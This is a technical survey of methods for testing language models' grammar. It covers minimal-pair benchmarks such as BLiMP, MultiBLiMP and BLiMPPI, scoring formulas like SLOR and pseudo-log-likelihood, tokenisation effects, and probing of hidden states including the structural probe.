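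A pair can differ by a single word and still be unfair. Hu and colleagues count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" among their seven example minimal pairs because one edit separates them. But by their own definition, the ungrammatical string has to be a likely attempt at the grammatical string's message, and "The moon emerge" is far more likely to be a botched "The moon emerges". Even "The moons emerges" is one slip away from "The moon emerges", which could raise its probability above that of "The moons emerge". The derivation excludes such cases by assuming that nearby messages have about the same influence in every pair, an assumption that has to be tested for each benchmark.

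### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the account and tested them on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, including those in BLiMP. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and a smaller model from each family for Chinese.

They first predicted that the two log-probabilities in a pair would rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message, and that this correlation would weaken as the two sentences differed more in meaning. They estimated the difference in meaning with a separate model that turns sentences of similar meaning into similar vectors. The results in both languages largely matched these predictions. But this is weak support, because two sentences that share most of their words would have correlated probabilities under almost any theory, including one in which the language model only counts how common each word is.

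Their prediction about human judgments was riskier. If the message's effect on probability cancels out within a pair, the gap in log-probability should correlate with the gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences. The ratings came from earlier studies in which people scored each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues first dropped the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most. One dropped pair matched a sentence about bruised apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence", which clearly expresses a different message.

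The gaps correlated in both languages. The correlation should also have weakened as the paired sentences grew less alike in meaning. It generally did in English, but the Chinese data showed no clear sign of this. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how closely they matched, that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the model used to measure similarity of meaning was worse in Chinese. The Chinese set also had only 213 pairs, sorted into ten groups of about 20 at most, which is too few for a reliable correlation. The Chinese result is therefore only weak evidence against the account, but this part of the prediction has support only in English.

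The last prediction was that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs were broken up and pooled. The models got about 80% of pairs right, but the AUC for pooled sentences never exceeded 0.75 with any of five scoring formulas. The two figures are comparable because the only difference is that AUC compares each grammatical sentence with a random ungrammatical one instead of its own partner. Plain log-probability was not among the best of the five formulas.

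### Should there be a threshold?

Critics had already found this overlap and drawn a very different conclusion from it. A fluent speaker can tell that "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is wrong without seeing a corrected version. A sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, so it can be judged on its own. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, argue that if a model's probabilities were informative about grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

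They looked for a threshold that would separate correct sentences from incorrect ones in the scores of two GPT-3 models, which other researchers had reported to perform at or near ceiling on minimal pairs. The best possible threshold sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other. When asked directly whether sentences were correct, the same models had scored 59% and 56%. On this view, the minimal-pair format produces the impressive result, because a tester who already knows the rule gives the model a second string that differs only in that rule. No speaker needs that help, so calling the result human-like compares people and models on different tasks.

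Hu and colleagues reply that the overlap follows from their account. Suppose the log-probabilities of messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and a grammatical error always lowers a sentence's log-probability by 5. These numbers are invented, but not unrealistic for whole sentences. The grammatical sentence in every pair is then more probable, so the model scores 100%. But a random grammatical sentence is more probable than a random ungrammatical one only 64% of the time, and the best threshold sorts only 60% of the sentences correctly. So 60% accuracy with a threshold is not evidence that a model is insensitive to grammar.

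No threshold on unadjusted probability can perfectly separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings. Grammatical sentences can be of any length, and their probabilities shrink towards zero as the sentences get longer. A language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so any ungrammatical string is more probable than infinitely many grammatical sentences.

The overlap is also compatible with models nearly always writing grammatically, though Hu and colleagues call this counterintuitive. If ungrammatical sentences make up 1% of the total probability, 99% of sampled sentences will be grammatical, even though many individual ungrammatical sentences are more probable than many unusual but correct ones.

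This reply refutes the claim that a threshold on probability *should* exist, but it doesn't fully explain the observation behind that claim. People can usually judge a sentence's grammar regardless of how odd its message is, whereas in a minimal-pair test the tester has to control for oddness by matching the messages. Hu and colleagues say that a test should suit the system being tested, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by its ability to solve a Rubik's cube. That is reasonable, but passing every pair doesn't show that a model can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in isolation. If models do make that distinction, it may be easier to find in their hidden states, where a probe in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* separated unpaired sentences better than log-probability did.

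### Correcting for length and rare words

A tester can remove some of the irrelevant variation in probability with arithmetic. The simplest correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, as in the Ukrainian study. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, also corrects for word frequency:

SLOR = (log-probability of the sentence − sum of the log-frequencies of its tokens) ÷ number of tokens

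Here, a token's frequency is its share of all tokens in a large body of text. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR equals the average amount by which the preceding context raises the log-probability of each token. Here is how it works on four sentences of five tokens each, again with invented numbers:

| Sentence | Log-probability | Sum of log-frequencies | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tall tree fell. | −20 | −30 | 2.0 |
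| A tall yucca fell. | −27 | −37 | 2.0 |
| A tree tall fell. | −25 | −30 | 1.0 |
| A tall idea fell. | −27 | −29 | 0.4 |

"A tree tall fell" has a higher log-probability than the grammatical sentence about a yucca, only because "yucca" is a rare word. SLOR corrects for word rarity. "A tall idea fell" is also grammatical and uses common words, but it still scores below "A tree tall fell" because hardly anyone would want to say it, and SLOR has no term to correct for that.

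This is probably why the corrections helped only a little. Hu and colleagues separated pooled sentences best with SLOR and average log-probability per token, but still got no AUC above 0.75. Within pairs, the corrections matter when the two sentences differ in length or in how common their words are. They change nothing when one sentence reorders the tokens of the other, since both get the same adjustment. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) scored the Romanian minimal pairs in *BLiMP-RO* with SLOR, citing earlier work in which it predicted people's ratings better than other whole-sentence scores did.

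### The cold laptops experiment

The critics have since published new data. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025), whose current version responds to Hu and colleagues by name, tests whether bad grammar affects probability in a distinctive way. The study took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending of each in four ways. "Cold beer" is merely less frequent, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is strange, and "cold laptops" makes no sense.

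Leivada, Montero and colleagues reasoned that if probability were a proxy for grammaticality, "water cold" should cause the largest drop in probability. It caused a much larger drop than "cold beer" in all eight models. But "cold laptops" caused a significantly larger drop than "water cold" in every model, and "cold tears" caused about as large a drop as "water cold" in seven models and a larger one in the eighth. They liken the usual inference from probability to grammaticality to detecting too much salt from a diner's look of disgust, when too much oregano would produce the same look.

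The experiment is good evidence against inferring bad grammar from a low probability. The paper acknowledges that it used only one kind of grammatical violation, and that "water cold" follows a word order that is normal in Spanish, a language these multilingual models may have learned. The experiment does not contradict the account of Hu and colleagues. In their terms, "water cold" keeps the message and adds an error, while "cold laptops" contains no error but expresses a message that almost nobody would want to convey. Their account allows the second change to lower the probability more than the first.

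The salt analogy also reverses the tester's question. The tester already knows which dish has too much salt and wants to find out whether the diner can taste it. If the diner consistently grimaces at the salty dish but not at an otherwise identical one, the diner can taste the difference. Oregano would cause the same grimace, but that doesn't matter as long as both dishes contain the same amount of it. Psychologists often rely on measures like this. Readers slow down for many reasons, but a controlled comparison can still show that grammar is one of them.

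The critics do establish that a gap in log-probability does not by itself show what caused it. A gap of 2.1 is evidence about agreement only because the tester built the pair to differ in agreement and nothing else. If the pair also differs in something the tester overlooked, the gap may have nothing to do with the agreement rule.

### What a perfect score leaves open

A difference in probability can reflect how closely words are related rather than knowledge of what is possible. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether models assign lower probability to impossible events than to merely unlikely ones. Under some conditions, every model in the study, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance. The models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". Brakes are more closely related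 to cars than explorers are, and that association evidently outweighed the impossibility. If the impossible sentences had happened to contain the less related words, the same models could have scored well, and a tester might have concluded that they understood what is possible.

The same kind of accident can happen in grammar tests. A test might contain 1,000 agreement pairs in which every plural subject follows "these" and every singular subject follows "this". A model could get all of them right by matching the verb to "these" or "this" and ignoring the noun. If the pairs were randomly drawn, a perfect score would let the tester be 95% confident that the model would fail fewer than about 3 in 1,000 pairs of the same kind, but the tester could not extend that confidence to sentences that begin with "the".

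*BLiMP-RO* gives some idea of how well a model can score using surface patterns alone. Popa and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the same 10 million words of captions from children's videos. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, chose the right sentence 61% of the time. GPT-2 scored 73% and another neural network, GPT-BERT, scored 77%. The trigram model got nearly half as far above chance as the neural networks did, even though it cannot represent a subject more than two words back. Large pretrained models scored between 82% and 92%, so short word sequences are unlikely to explain most of their success. Longer-range regularities that coincide with the rule are harder to exclude.

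The same scores can count as knowledge of a rule under one theory of syntax and partial knowledge under another, because theories disagree about what the rule covers. In "I know what the actress bought yesterday", "what" stands for the missing object of "bought". English allows such gaps in some places and not in others, and Futrell reports that fairly simple models learned many of these restrictions, with some failures. Other linguists replied that the models fail on related constructions in which one question word fills two gaps, as in "Which report did you file without reading?" Futrell answers that theories of syntax disagree about whether those constructions involve the same rule.

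Better pairs can rule out particular shortcuts, such as matching the verb to "these". A perfect score would show that the model is reliably sensitive to the contrast in the sentences tested, but several internal mechanisms could produce that sensitivity. In Pythia-1b, for example, the attention heads responsible for agreement changed during training while the scores barely changed.

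## Why output-only tests suit comparisons across architectures, and where the comparison fails

A score on minimal pairs is the same kind of number whatever mechanism produced it. This is a weakness for a tester who wants to explain one model, but an advantage for one who wants to compare fifty models built in different ways. The case for using output-only tests in such comparisons rests on four premises:

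1. Every language model outputs probabilities for text, so the same test runs on all of them.
2. The tester does not have to choose a layer or match hidden states of different sizes.
3. No trained probe can add its own ability to the score.
4. The tests cost little to run.

These hold up well for models that read left to right and split text in similar ways. For other models, at least one usually needs qualifying.

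### What the tester does not have to choose

Output-only tests can include even a 5-gram model, which estimates each word's probability from counts of how often the word follows the four before it. The model has no layers or hidden states for a probe to read, but it gives every sentence a probability, so a tester can rank it alongside a transformer with 70 billion parameters.

Choosing which layers to probe is hard because the most useful ones can differ between tasks. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) trained probes for seven properties on each layer of 12-layer models, giving 84 accuracies per model. They looked for the three accuracies that best predicted how well a model would do after fine-tuning. The best three came from layers 1, 1 and 12 when the task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and from layers 2, 8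 and 9 when it was deciding whether a sentence answers a question. A tester comparing a 12-layer model with a 32-layer one would also have to decide which layers correspond.

Direct measurement avoids these problems. It also trains nothing, so there is no probe that could learn part of the task from its own training examples. The tester still has to choose a scoring formula, and that choice can change which model scores higher.

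### What the tests cost

Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning on six tasks took about 30 GPU hours. Their probing took 0.7 GPU hours, less than a fortieth as much, plus 1.3 CPU hours. They used a trained probe that read hidden states, so the saving did not come from output-only testing.

An output-only test also has to run every sentence through the model, which probably used most of the 0.7 GPU hours. Leaving out the classifiers would mainly save the 1.3 CPU hours. With a larger model, that saving would be a smaller share of the total, because running the model would take more compute while training a small classifier would take hardly any more. Output-only tests therefore use far less compute than fine-tuning but only a little less than probes. They do save labelled data, since Zhu and colleagues drew 1,200 labelled examples per class for each property.

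A separate question is whether a low-compute test can replace fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues' best three accuracies predicted fine-tuned performance with errors roughly 40% to 80% smaller than random numbers did. But they searched through combinations of 84 accuracies with only 25 models, 20 of which were deliberately damaged copies of four others, so some of that success is probably due to chance.

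### Agreement in 101 languages

The largest comparisons use minimal pairs. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) tested 42 models on 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. A program made the pairs by taking sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts annotated for grammar, and changing the number, person or gender of the verb or participle.

A test pair works across languages only if the changed sentence is wrong in each of them. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and in the annotated texts 84% of plural subjects that came before their verb took a singular one. A model that preferred the singular verb would be right about Turkish but fail the pair. Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted how often subjects and verbs matched in each language and left out the cases where agreement was clearly optional.

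The base versions of Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B scored highest among the multilingual models, both with 90.2%. Goldfish is a collection of small models, each with at most 500 million parameters and trained on at most one gigabyte of text in a single language. It covers 70 of the 101 languages and beat both larger models on average there, with 93.8% against 93.2% for Gemma and 92.6% for Llama. Goldfish was significantly better than every other model in 14 languages, compared with three for Gemma and two for Llama.

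A comparison this broad would have been very hard to run with probes. The result suggests that a large model can perform poorly in a language that makes up a tiny part of its training text. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that regional models may better serve communities with little text online.

### Polarity items in 33 languages

In October 2026, Güven, Rogers and colleagues ranked an even wider range of models in *BLiMPPI*, on a rarer piece of grammar called negative polarity items. These are words such as "anymore" that generally need a negation or something like it nearby, so "She does not drink milk anymore" is fine and "She drinks milk anymore" is not. They made 12,866 pairs in 33 languages, mostly by altering natural sentences.

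They tested 12 multilingual models, Goldfish models trained on 100 megabytes or one gigabyte of text, and 5-gram models. The table gives the percent accuracy of some of these models, averaged over languages. The last two columns separate the pairs that the 5-gram models got right from those they got wrong.

| Model | All pairs | 5-gram right | 5-gram wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 63.2 | 100 | 0 |
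| Qwen3 8B | 85.4 | 88.4 | 80.6 |
| Goldfish, 100 MB | 86.5 | 93.5 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.6 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Goldfish, 1 GB | 94.8 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |

Gemma 3 27B did best overall. Models trained on a balanced mix of languages did better than others of similar size, as in *MultiBLiMP*. Every model did worse on the pairs that the 5-gram models got wrong, and Güven and colleagues found that whether the 5-gram models failed on a pair predicted errors better than anything else they checked. They recommend an n-gram baseline for every benchmark of this kind.

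The split also shows that models with nearly equal scores can succeed on different pairs. The larger Goldfish models beat Llama 70B on the pairs solvable from short word sequences and lose to it on the rest. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the Goldfish and 5-gram models learned from the same text and so probably picked up some of the same chance word combinations, which help on some pairs and hurt on others.

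Small differences in the ranking mean little. Goldfish scores 0.2 points above Llama 70B, but its average leaves out Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the hardest languages in the set, because there is no one-gigabyte Goldfish model for it. On the 32 languages that both cover, Llama is narrowly ahead, with an average of 94.9%. The average also gives each language equal weight, although Russian has 4,199 pairs and Indonesian has six, so one Indonesian pair moves a model's overall score by half a point. Llama 8B (88.5%) got one Indonesian pair wrong and would have ranked above Qwen3 14B (88.7%) if it had got that pair right.

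### Three kinds of test in the BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits training text for 2026 to 100 million words in the STRICT track and 10 million in STRICT-SMALL, and adds a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese. Much of the evaluation is zero-shot, with no further training for the task, and most of these tests compare the probabilities of two strings. Other tests require fine-tuning the model, and a third group compares its predictions with human data such as reading times.

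One entry shows why the organisers use several kinds of test. Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, built two models that learn how to split words while they train. SubSegGPT reads from left to right, like GPT-2. Like DeBERTa, SubSegDeBERTa is a masked model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. The table compares them with ordinary versions of both designs in the STRICT track. Its last column shows how much each model's word probabilities improved predictions of human reading times.

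| Model | Zero-shot average (%) | Fine-tuned average (%) | Reading-time improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50.6 | 67.8 | 6.9 |
| SubSegGPT | 50.8 | 67.1 | 1.6 |
| DeBERTa | 49.4 | 70.9 | 4.8 |
| SubSegDeBERTa | 53.7 | 70.4 | 2.5 |

A different model came first in each column. When trained on only 10 million words, SubSegGPT had the highest zero-shot and fine-tuned averages, and GPT-2 again came first on reading times. So even for four models of similar size, which one learned more from 100 million words depends on the measure, and a zero-shot ranking does not predict the other rankings. The zero-shot averages are also not far above chance (42.9% for this mix of tasks), because the models could barely do some of the tasks.

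### Masked models and pseudo-log-likelihood

Ranking DeBERTa alongside GPT-2 requires a workaround because DeBERTa is a masked model, which predicts each token from the text on both sides. Its token probabilities therefore do not multiply to give the probability of the sentence, as they do in a left-to-right model like GPT-2.

Testers usually substitute the pseudo-log-likelihood. They hide one token at a time, record the log-probability the model gives to the hidden token, and add up the results:

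pseudo-log-likelihood of a sentence = sum over its tokens of log P(token | all the other tokens)

A masked model needs 12 runs to score a 12-token sentence, while a left-to-right model needs one. An output-only test of a masked model can therefore take more compute than a probe, which can read all the hidden states after a single run.

The pseudo-log-likelihood is also not the logarithm of a probability. Suppose a language has only two sentences, "Cats purr" and "Dogs bark", each with a probability of 0.5. Anyone who sees "purr" knows that the hidden word is "Cats", and vice versa. Each hidden word therefore has a log-probability of 0, and these add up to a pseudo-log-likelihood of 0, as if each sentence had a probability of 1.

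A tester can still compare the scores of the two sentences in a pair, and masked models do well on such tests. But Hu, Wilcox and colleagues base the argument that links minimal pairs to knowledge of grammar on the probability of a string, so it does not automatically apply to a sum of this kind.

The formula has a more practical fault when the tokeniser splits a word. Suppose it splits "yucca" into "yuc" and "ca" in "A tall yucca fell", and take these invented log-probabilities:

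| What the model sees | "yuc" | "ca" | Total for "yucca" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the other tokens | −2.0 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| No later part of the same word | −9.0 | −0.1 | −9.1 |

In the upper row, each half of the word gives away the other half, so a rare word gets a high score. If "tree" is a single token with a log-probability of −3.0 in the same place, the model appears to find "yucca" more likely than "tree". Popa and colleagues describe this inflation and credit Kauf and Ivanova (2023) with a word-level version that avoids it. The corrected formula hides the later parts of a word along with the token being scored:

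corrected score = sum over tokens of log P(token | all the other tokens except later ones in the same word)

This gives the lower row of the table. The correction matters most when one sentence of a pair has a split word where the other has a whole one, which is common in languages with many word endings.

An output-only test does not remove the difference between one-sided and two-sided prediction. On Popa and colleagues' 508 hand-written Romanian items, the masked model RoBERT scored 92% and the left-to-right model RoGPT2 scored 90%. Some of RoBERT's two-point lead may come from the scoring formula. GPT-BERT learns both kinds of prediction and can run in either mode. Popa and colleagues ran it from left to right, so its lead over GPT-2 does not come from a difference in scoring formula.

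### Models without a fixed vocabulary

Meyer's two models depart further from the shared interface. An ordinary model scores a sentence under one split into tokens, whereas SubSegGPT adds up the probabilities of every permitted split. The word "cats" alone has eight, from the single piece "cats" to four separate letters. The model therefore outputs one log-probability for the whole sentence, while the BabyLM software requires one for each position.

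Meyer wrote a wrapper, code that converts the model's output into the form the software requires. It divides the sentence's log-probability equally among the characters, so the software gets the right total when it adds them up. By default, the software compares only the words that differ between the two sentences. Equal shares would make that comparison meaningless, so Meyer turned that setting off for SubSegGPT.

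These are sensible solutions, but they mean the models' scores probably don't come from exactly the same test. SubSegGPT's 78.2% on *BLiMP* is based on whole sentences, including the effect of the altered word on everything after it. If the organisers' GPT-2 baseline ran with the normal setting, its 74.7% is based on the altered words only.

The two masked models were also scored differently. The software hides one token at a time for DeBERTa, which scored 74.0%. Meyer hid one whole word at a time for SubSegDeBERTa, which scored 78.2%. Hiding whole words avoids the inflation described above, so some of the four-point gap could be due to the scoring. Rerunning DeBERTa with the word-level correction would show how much.

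### Tokenisation and length

Language models seem to give a word a lower probability when the tokeniser splits it into more pieces. Splitting doesn't have to have this effect, since a model could give "yucca" a log-probability of −9.1 as one token, or −9.0 and −0.1 as two, which add up to the same total. But Jumelet and colleagues modelled the log-probability gap between the correct and incorrect sentences in a pair, and found that it shrank when the correct verb had more pieces than the incorrect one. This held for Llama 70B, Gemma 27B and Goldfish. Because each model family has its own tokeniser, the same pair can be harder for one model than for another for reasons unrelated to grammar.

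*BLiMPPI* contains a likely example in Turkish, where the smaller Goldfish model scored only 62.7%, its lowest result in any language. Turkish marks negation with a suffix, and the same letters can turn a verb into a noun. Goldfish splits "duymadı" ("did not hear") and "duymayı" ("hearing", as an object) so that both begin with the token "duyma", which therefore does not show whether the sentence is negative. Another Turkish model, which splits the words after "duy", scored 75.5% with less training text. Güven and colleagues offer this tokenization explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, more data can overcome the problem, since the larger Goldfish model scored 93.2%.

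Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on its purpose. The low score is useful to someone choosing a model for writing Turkish, because they will be using its tokeniser too. But it would mislead someone asking whether the network can learn Turkish negation.

Raw scores from different models also can't be compared, because their tokenisers may split the same sentence differently. A sentence with a total log-probability of −28 averages −4 per token if the tokeniser splits it into seven tokens and −5.6 if it splits it into five. Accuracy on sentence pairs is safer to compare because each model only ranks two sentences under its own tokeniser.

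Sentence length can still change a ranking. Güven and colleagues made some ungrammatical sentences by deleting the negation and others by replacing it with another word. Deletion leaves a shorter sentence, which tends to have a higher total log-probability, so deletion pairs should be harder than substitution pairs. In the seven languages with both types, 12 of the 14 neural models scored lower on deletion pairs. Qwen3 32B scored 92.8% on substitution pairs and 86.8% on deletion pairs. Gemma 3 1B scored 88.6% on both, so it ranks below Qwen on substitution pairs but above it on deletion pairs.

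Güven and colleagues conclude that length does not distort the results. They reason that a length effect would have made the deleted pairs easier, but it seems that it would have made them harder. Their figures do not prove a length effect either, because the two types of pairs use different sentences, and a swapped-in word can make a sentence odd as well as ungrammatical. A tester who wants a ranking that does not depend on length should use pairs of equal-length sentences, or at least report the two types separately.

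### Chat tuning

In *MultiBLiMP*, as in Chen and Jumelet's comparison, chat models generally scored lower than their base versions. Jumelet and colleagues estimated the loss at 3.3 points, after allowing for model size and family. The loss varied a good deal between families. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 70B both scored 90.2% as base models, but their chat versions scored 85.8% and 89.3%, respectively.

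The test format is probably not the cause, at least for Gemma, since Jumelet and colleagues tried several conversation layouts with its chat models and saw no improvement. A ranking that includes both base and chat models should label which is which. Mixing them is sometimes hard to avoid, because developers do not always release a base version. Aya, for instance, appears in the *MultiBLiMP* results only as a chat model.

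### Comparing models and comparing architectures

*MultiBLiMP* and *BLiMPPI* compare finished models, which differ in architecture, size, tokeniser and training text all at once. Güven and colleagues had information about the training text's language mix for only two of their model families. These results therefore can't show whether Gemma outperforms Llama because of its design or its training text.

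To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers have to train the models themselves on the same text. Popa and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, using five training runs for each condition. On their larger set of 5,942 Romanian pairs, GPT-BERT scored 2 to 5 points higher than GPT-2 in every condition. Training on ten times as much text raised either model's accuracy by about 9 points. At that rate, doubling the text would add about 2.7 points, so a modest difference in training data could hide a real advantage of one architecture or make it seem to have one it lacks.

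Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, asked whether building sentence structure into a network helps. They compared a plain transformer with three architectures that infer a tree or a set of links between words as they process text. All four had about 15 million parameters, used the same tokeniser and were trained on the same 100 million tokens of English. The plain transformer scored highest on *BLiMP*, with 76.3%, followed by StructFormer with 73.5%, GPST with 72.4% and UDGN with 69.8%.

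The ranking changed when Arps and colleagues trained the same architectures on artificial languages made of nested brackets. An ungrammatical string in these languages might close two brackets in the wrong order, sometimes far apart. GPST did best on strings longer than those in training, and its accuracy fell least as the distance between the brackets grew. The plain transformer ranked near the bottom. So even with matched data, the result applies to an architecture on a particular kind of task. The English comparison also includes both masked and left-to-right models. Arps and colleagues used the word-level correction for the masked ones, but the scoring may still affect the comparison.

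BabyLM lies between these two kinds of comparison. It limits how many words a model may train on and how often, but entrants can replace the official text with their own and use a second model to give feedback during training. An entry may therefore win because its text was better. Meyer avoided this by training on the official text and comparing each new model with a baseline of the same basic design.

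### Comparing hidden states across models

A tester can compare hidden states across models indirectly, by training a separate probe on each model and comparing the probes' scores, though arguments for output-only tests sometimes claim that no comparison is possible. The vectors themselves do not match. One model may use 2,048 numbers per token and another 4,096, and even two vectors of the same length can store the same information in different directions.

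Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *Holmes*, a benchmark that uses over 200 datasets to test more than 50 models on syntax, word structure, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. Larger models generally did better. Architecture and instruction tuning also made a difference, especially for syntax and word structure. But *Holmes* compared existing models trained on different data, so the effect of architecture is no easier to isolate than in *MultiBLiMP*. *Holmes* also depends on access to hidden states and on the choice of probe. Still, it shows that probes can be used to rank dozens of models, both masked and left-to-right, without a pseudo-log-likelihood.

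Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, went further in October 2026 and used one probe on several models. They first gave every model the same set of example texts, called anchors. They then described each new text by the angles between its hidden states and those of the anchors:

angle between u and v = arccos(u · v ÷ (length of u × length of v))

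Suppose one model has hidden states of two numbers and gives a text the vector (1, 1) and two anchors the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The text's vector is at 45 degrees to each anchor's. A second model with three numbers per hidden state might give the text (0, 2, 2) and the anchors (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These vectors look unrelated to the first model's, but both angles are again 45 degrees. With 300 anchors, every text gets 300 angles, whatever the size of the model's hidden states. Bakker and Louizos joined the hidden states from all the layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they did not have to choose a layer.

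A probe trained on one model's angles and applied unchanged to another model kept, on average, at least 85% of the AUC above chance that a probe trained on the second model's own angles achieved. The results varied widely, however. In one set of tests, the probes had to predict from the hidden states which of two answers to a question was correct. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the AUC was 0.96 for both same-model and transferred probes. On TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUC was 0.89 for same-model probes and 0.73 for transferred ones, so the transferred probes kept only 58% of the AUC above chance.

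On TruthfulQA, probes trained on each model's own angles did well, so the information was decodable in all of the models. Transferred probes did badly, apparently because the models arranged the information differently. A low score for a transferred probe is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the information. To compare how much information models hold, a tester still has to train a new probe on each one.

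## What methods that read hidden states can show

A tester with access to a model's hidden states can quickly train a probe on them, and the probe is often highly accurate. Finding out whether that accuracy is evidence of anything about the model takes more work.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the hidden state at "cabinet", in "The keys to the cabinet", contains the information that the subject is plural. With a linear probe, the most common kind, the tester would:

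1. Collect a few thousand prefixes and label each one singular or plural according to its subject, varying the other nouns so that they don't give the label away.
2. Run every prefix through the model, with its weights fixed, and save the hidden state at one chosen layer and token.
3. Set some prefixes aside for testing, ideally ones whose subjects don't occur in the rest.
4. Fit the probe on the remaining prefixes. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until totals above zero mostly go with "plural" and totals below zero with "singular".
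5. Measure the probe's accuracy on the prefixes set aside.

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Belinkov describes two common baselines: always guessing the most frequent label, and training the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Probes often do fairly well on random networks, because even an untrained network's hidden states depend on the input words.

The tester can build the simplest linear probe without iterative training, by averaging the hidden states in each class and subtracting one average from the other. If hidden states for plural subjects average (3, 1) and those for singular subjects average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so the probe uses only the first number. It classifies a new hidden state as plural if that number is above 2, the midpoint between 1 and 3.

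*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* uses this method on 25 models, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It fits each probe on 1,600 sentences and repeats the fitting 100 times with different samples. A probe counts as successful only if it beats probes fitted on shuffled labels by at least 5 points. Probes fitted on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook succeeded on 13% of the sets in BLiMP for the smallest model and 94% for Qwen3-14B.

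### The structural probe

A label such as "plural" describes one word, but grammar also relates words to each other. Linguists often draw these relations as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In one style of tree, "The keys to the cabinet are" has links between "are" and "keys", "keys" and "to", and "to" and "cabinet". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Keys" is 1 link away from "are", while "cabinet" is 3 links away, even though it comes right before "are" in the sentence.

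Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states reproduce these distances. Their probe is a matrix B that transforms every hidden state in the same way. For words i and j with hidden states h_i and h_j, the probe's estimate of their distance is:

estimated distance = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

The bars stand for the length of a vector. Training adjusts B to minimize the average gap between the estimated and true distances, over all pairs of words in thousands of sentences that already have trees.

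Suppose each of a model's hidden states has four numbers, with (0, 0, 0, 5) for "are", (1, 0, 0, 9) for "keys", (1, 1, 0, 2) for "to" and (1, 1, 1, 8) for "cabinet". The fourth number has nothing to do with syntax, and the trained B drops it.

| Pair | Distance in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| are, keys | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| keys, to | 1 | 50 | 1 |
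| to, cabinet | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| are, to | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| keys, cabinet | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| are, cabinet | 3 | 12 | 3 |

The example also shows why squared distances suit trees. If every link has its own direction, at right angles to the others, each link on a path adds 1 to the squared distance.

To score the probe, the tester connects all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance, then counts how many true links this recovers. This is the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS). In the example, it is 0 out of 3 before the transformation and 3 out of 3 after it.

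On newspaper sentences, Hewitt and Manning's probe reached a UUAS of 82.5% for BERT-large and 77.0% for ELMo, an older model built from LSTMs. A baseline that linked each word to the next scored 48.9%, and a version of ELMo with a random, untrained LSTM layer scored 59.8%. So the trained models' hidden states contained a good deal of information about the sentences' syntax trees, even though the models hadn't been trained on any trees.

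Hewitt and Manning expected a more complex probe to recover more links, but wanted to test one strict hypothesis about how a model stores syntax. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) later found that a conventional parser of the same size had a higher UUAS than their probe in seven languages. UUAS therefore depends on the probe's design as well as on the model.

### What a probe adds to an output-only test

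A probe can locate information within the network. For BERT and ELMo, the structural probe scored highest in layers between the input and the output. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* also compares positions within a sentence. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error becomes clear at "likes". Probes detected the error at that word and at the end of the sentence, but not at the word before it.

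Probes also provide evidence about how a model stores information, which minimal-pair scores do not. Hewitt and Manning varied the number of output dimensions of their probe's matrix B and found no improvement beyond 64 or 128, although the hidden states had 768 or 1,024. The tree distances they could recover were therefore encoded in a fairly small part of the space.

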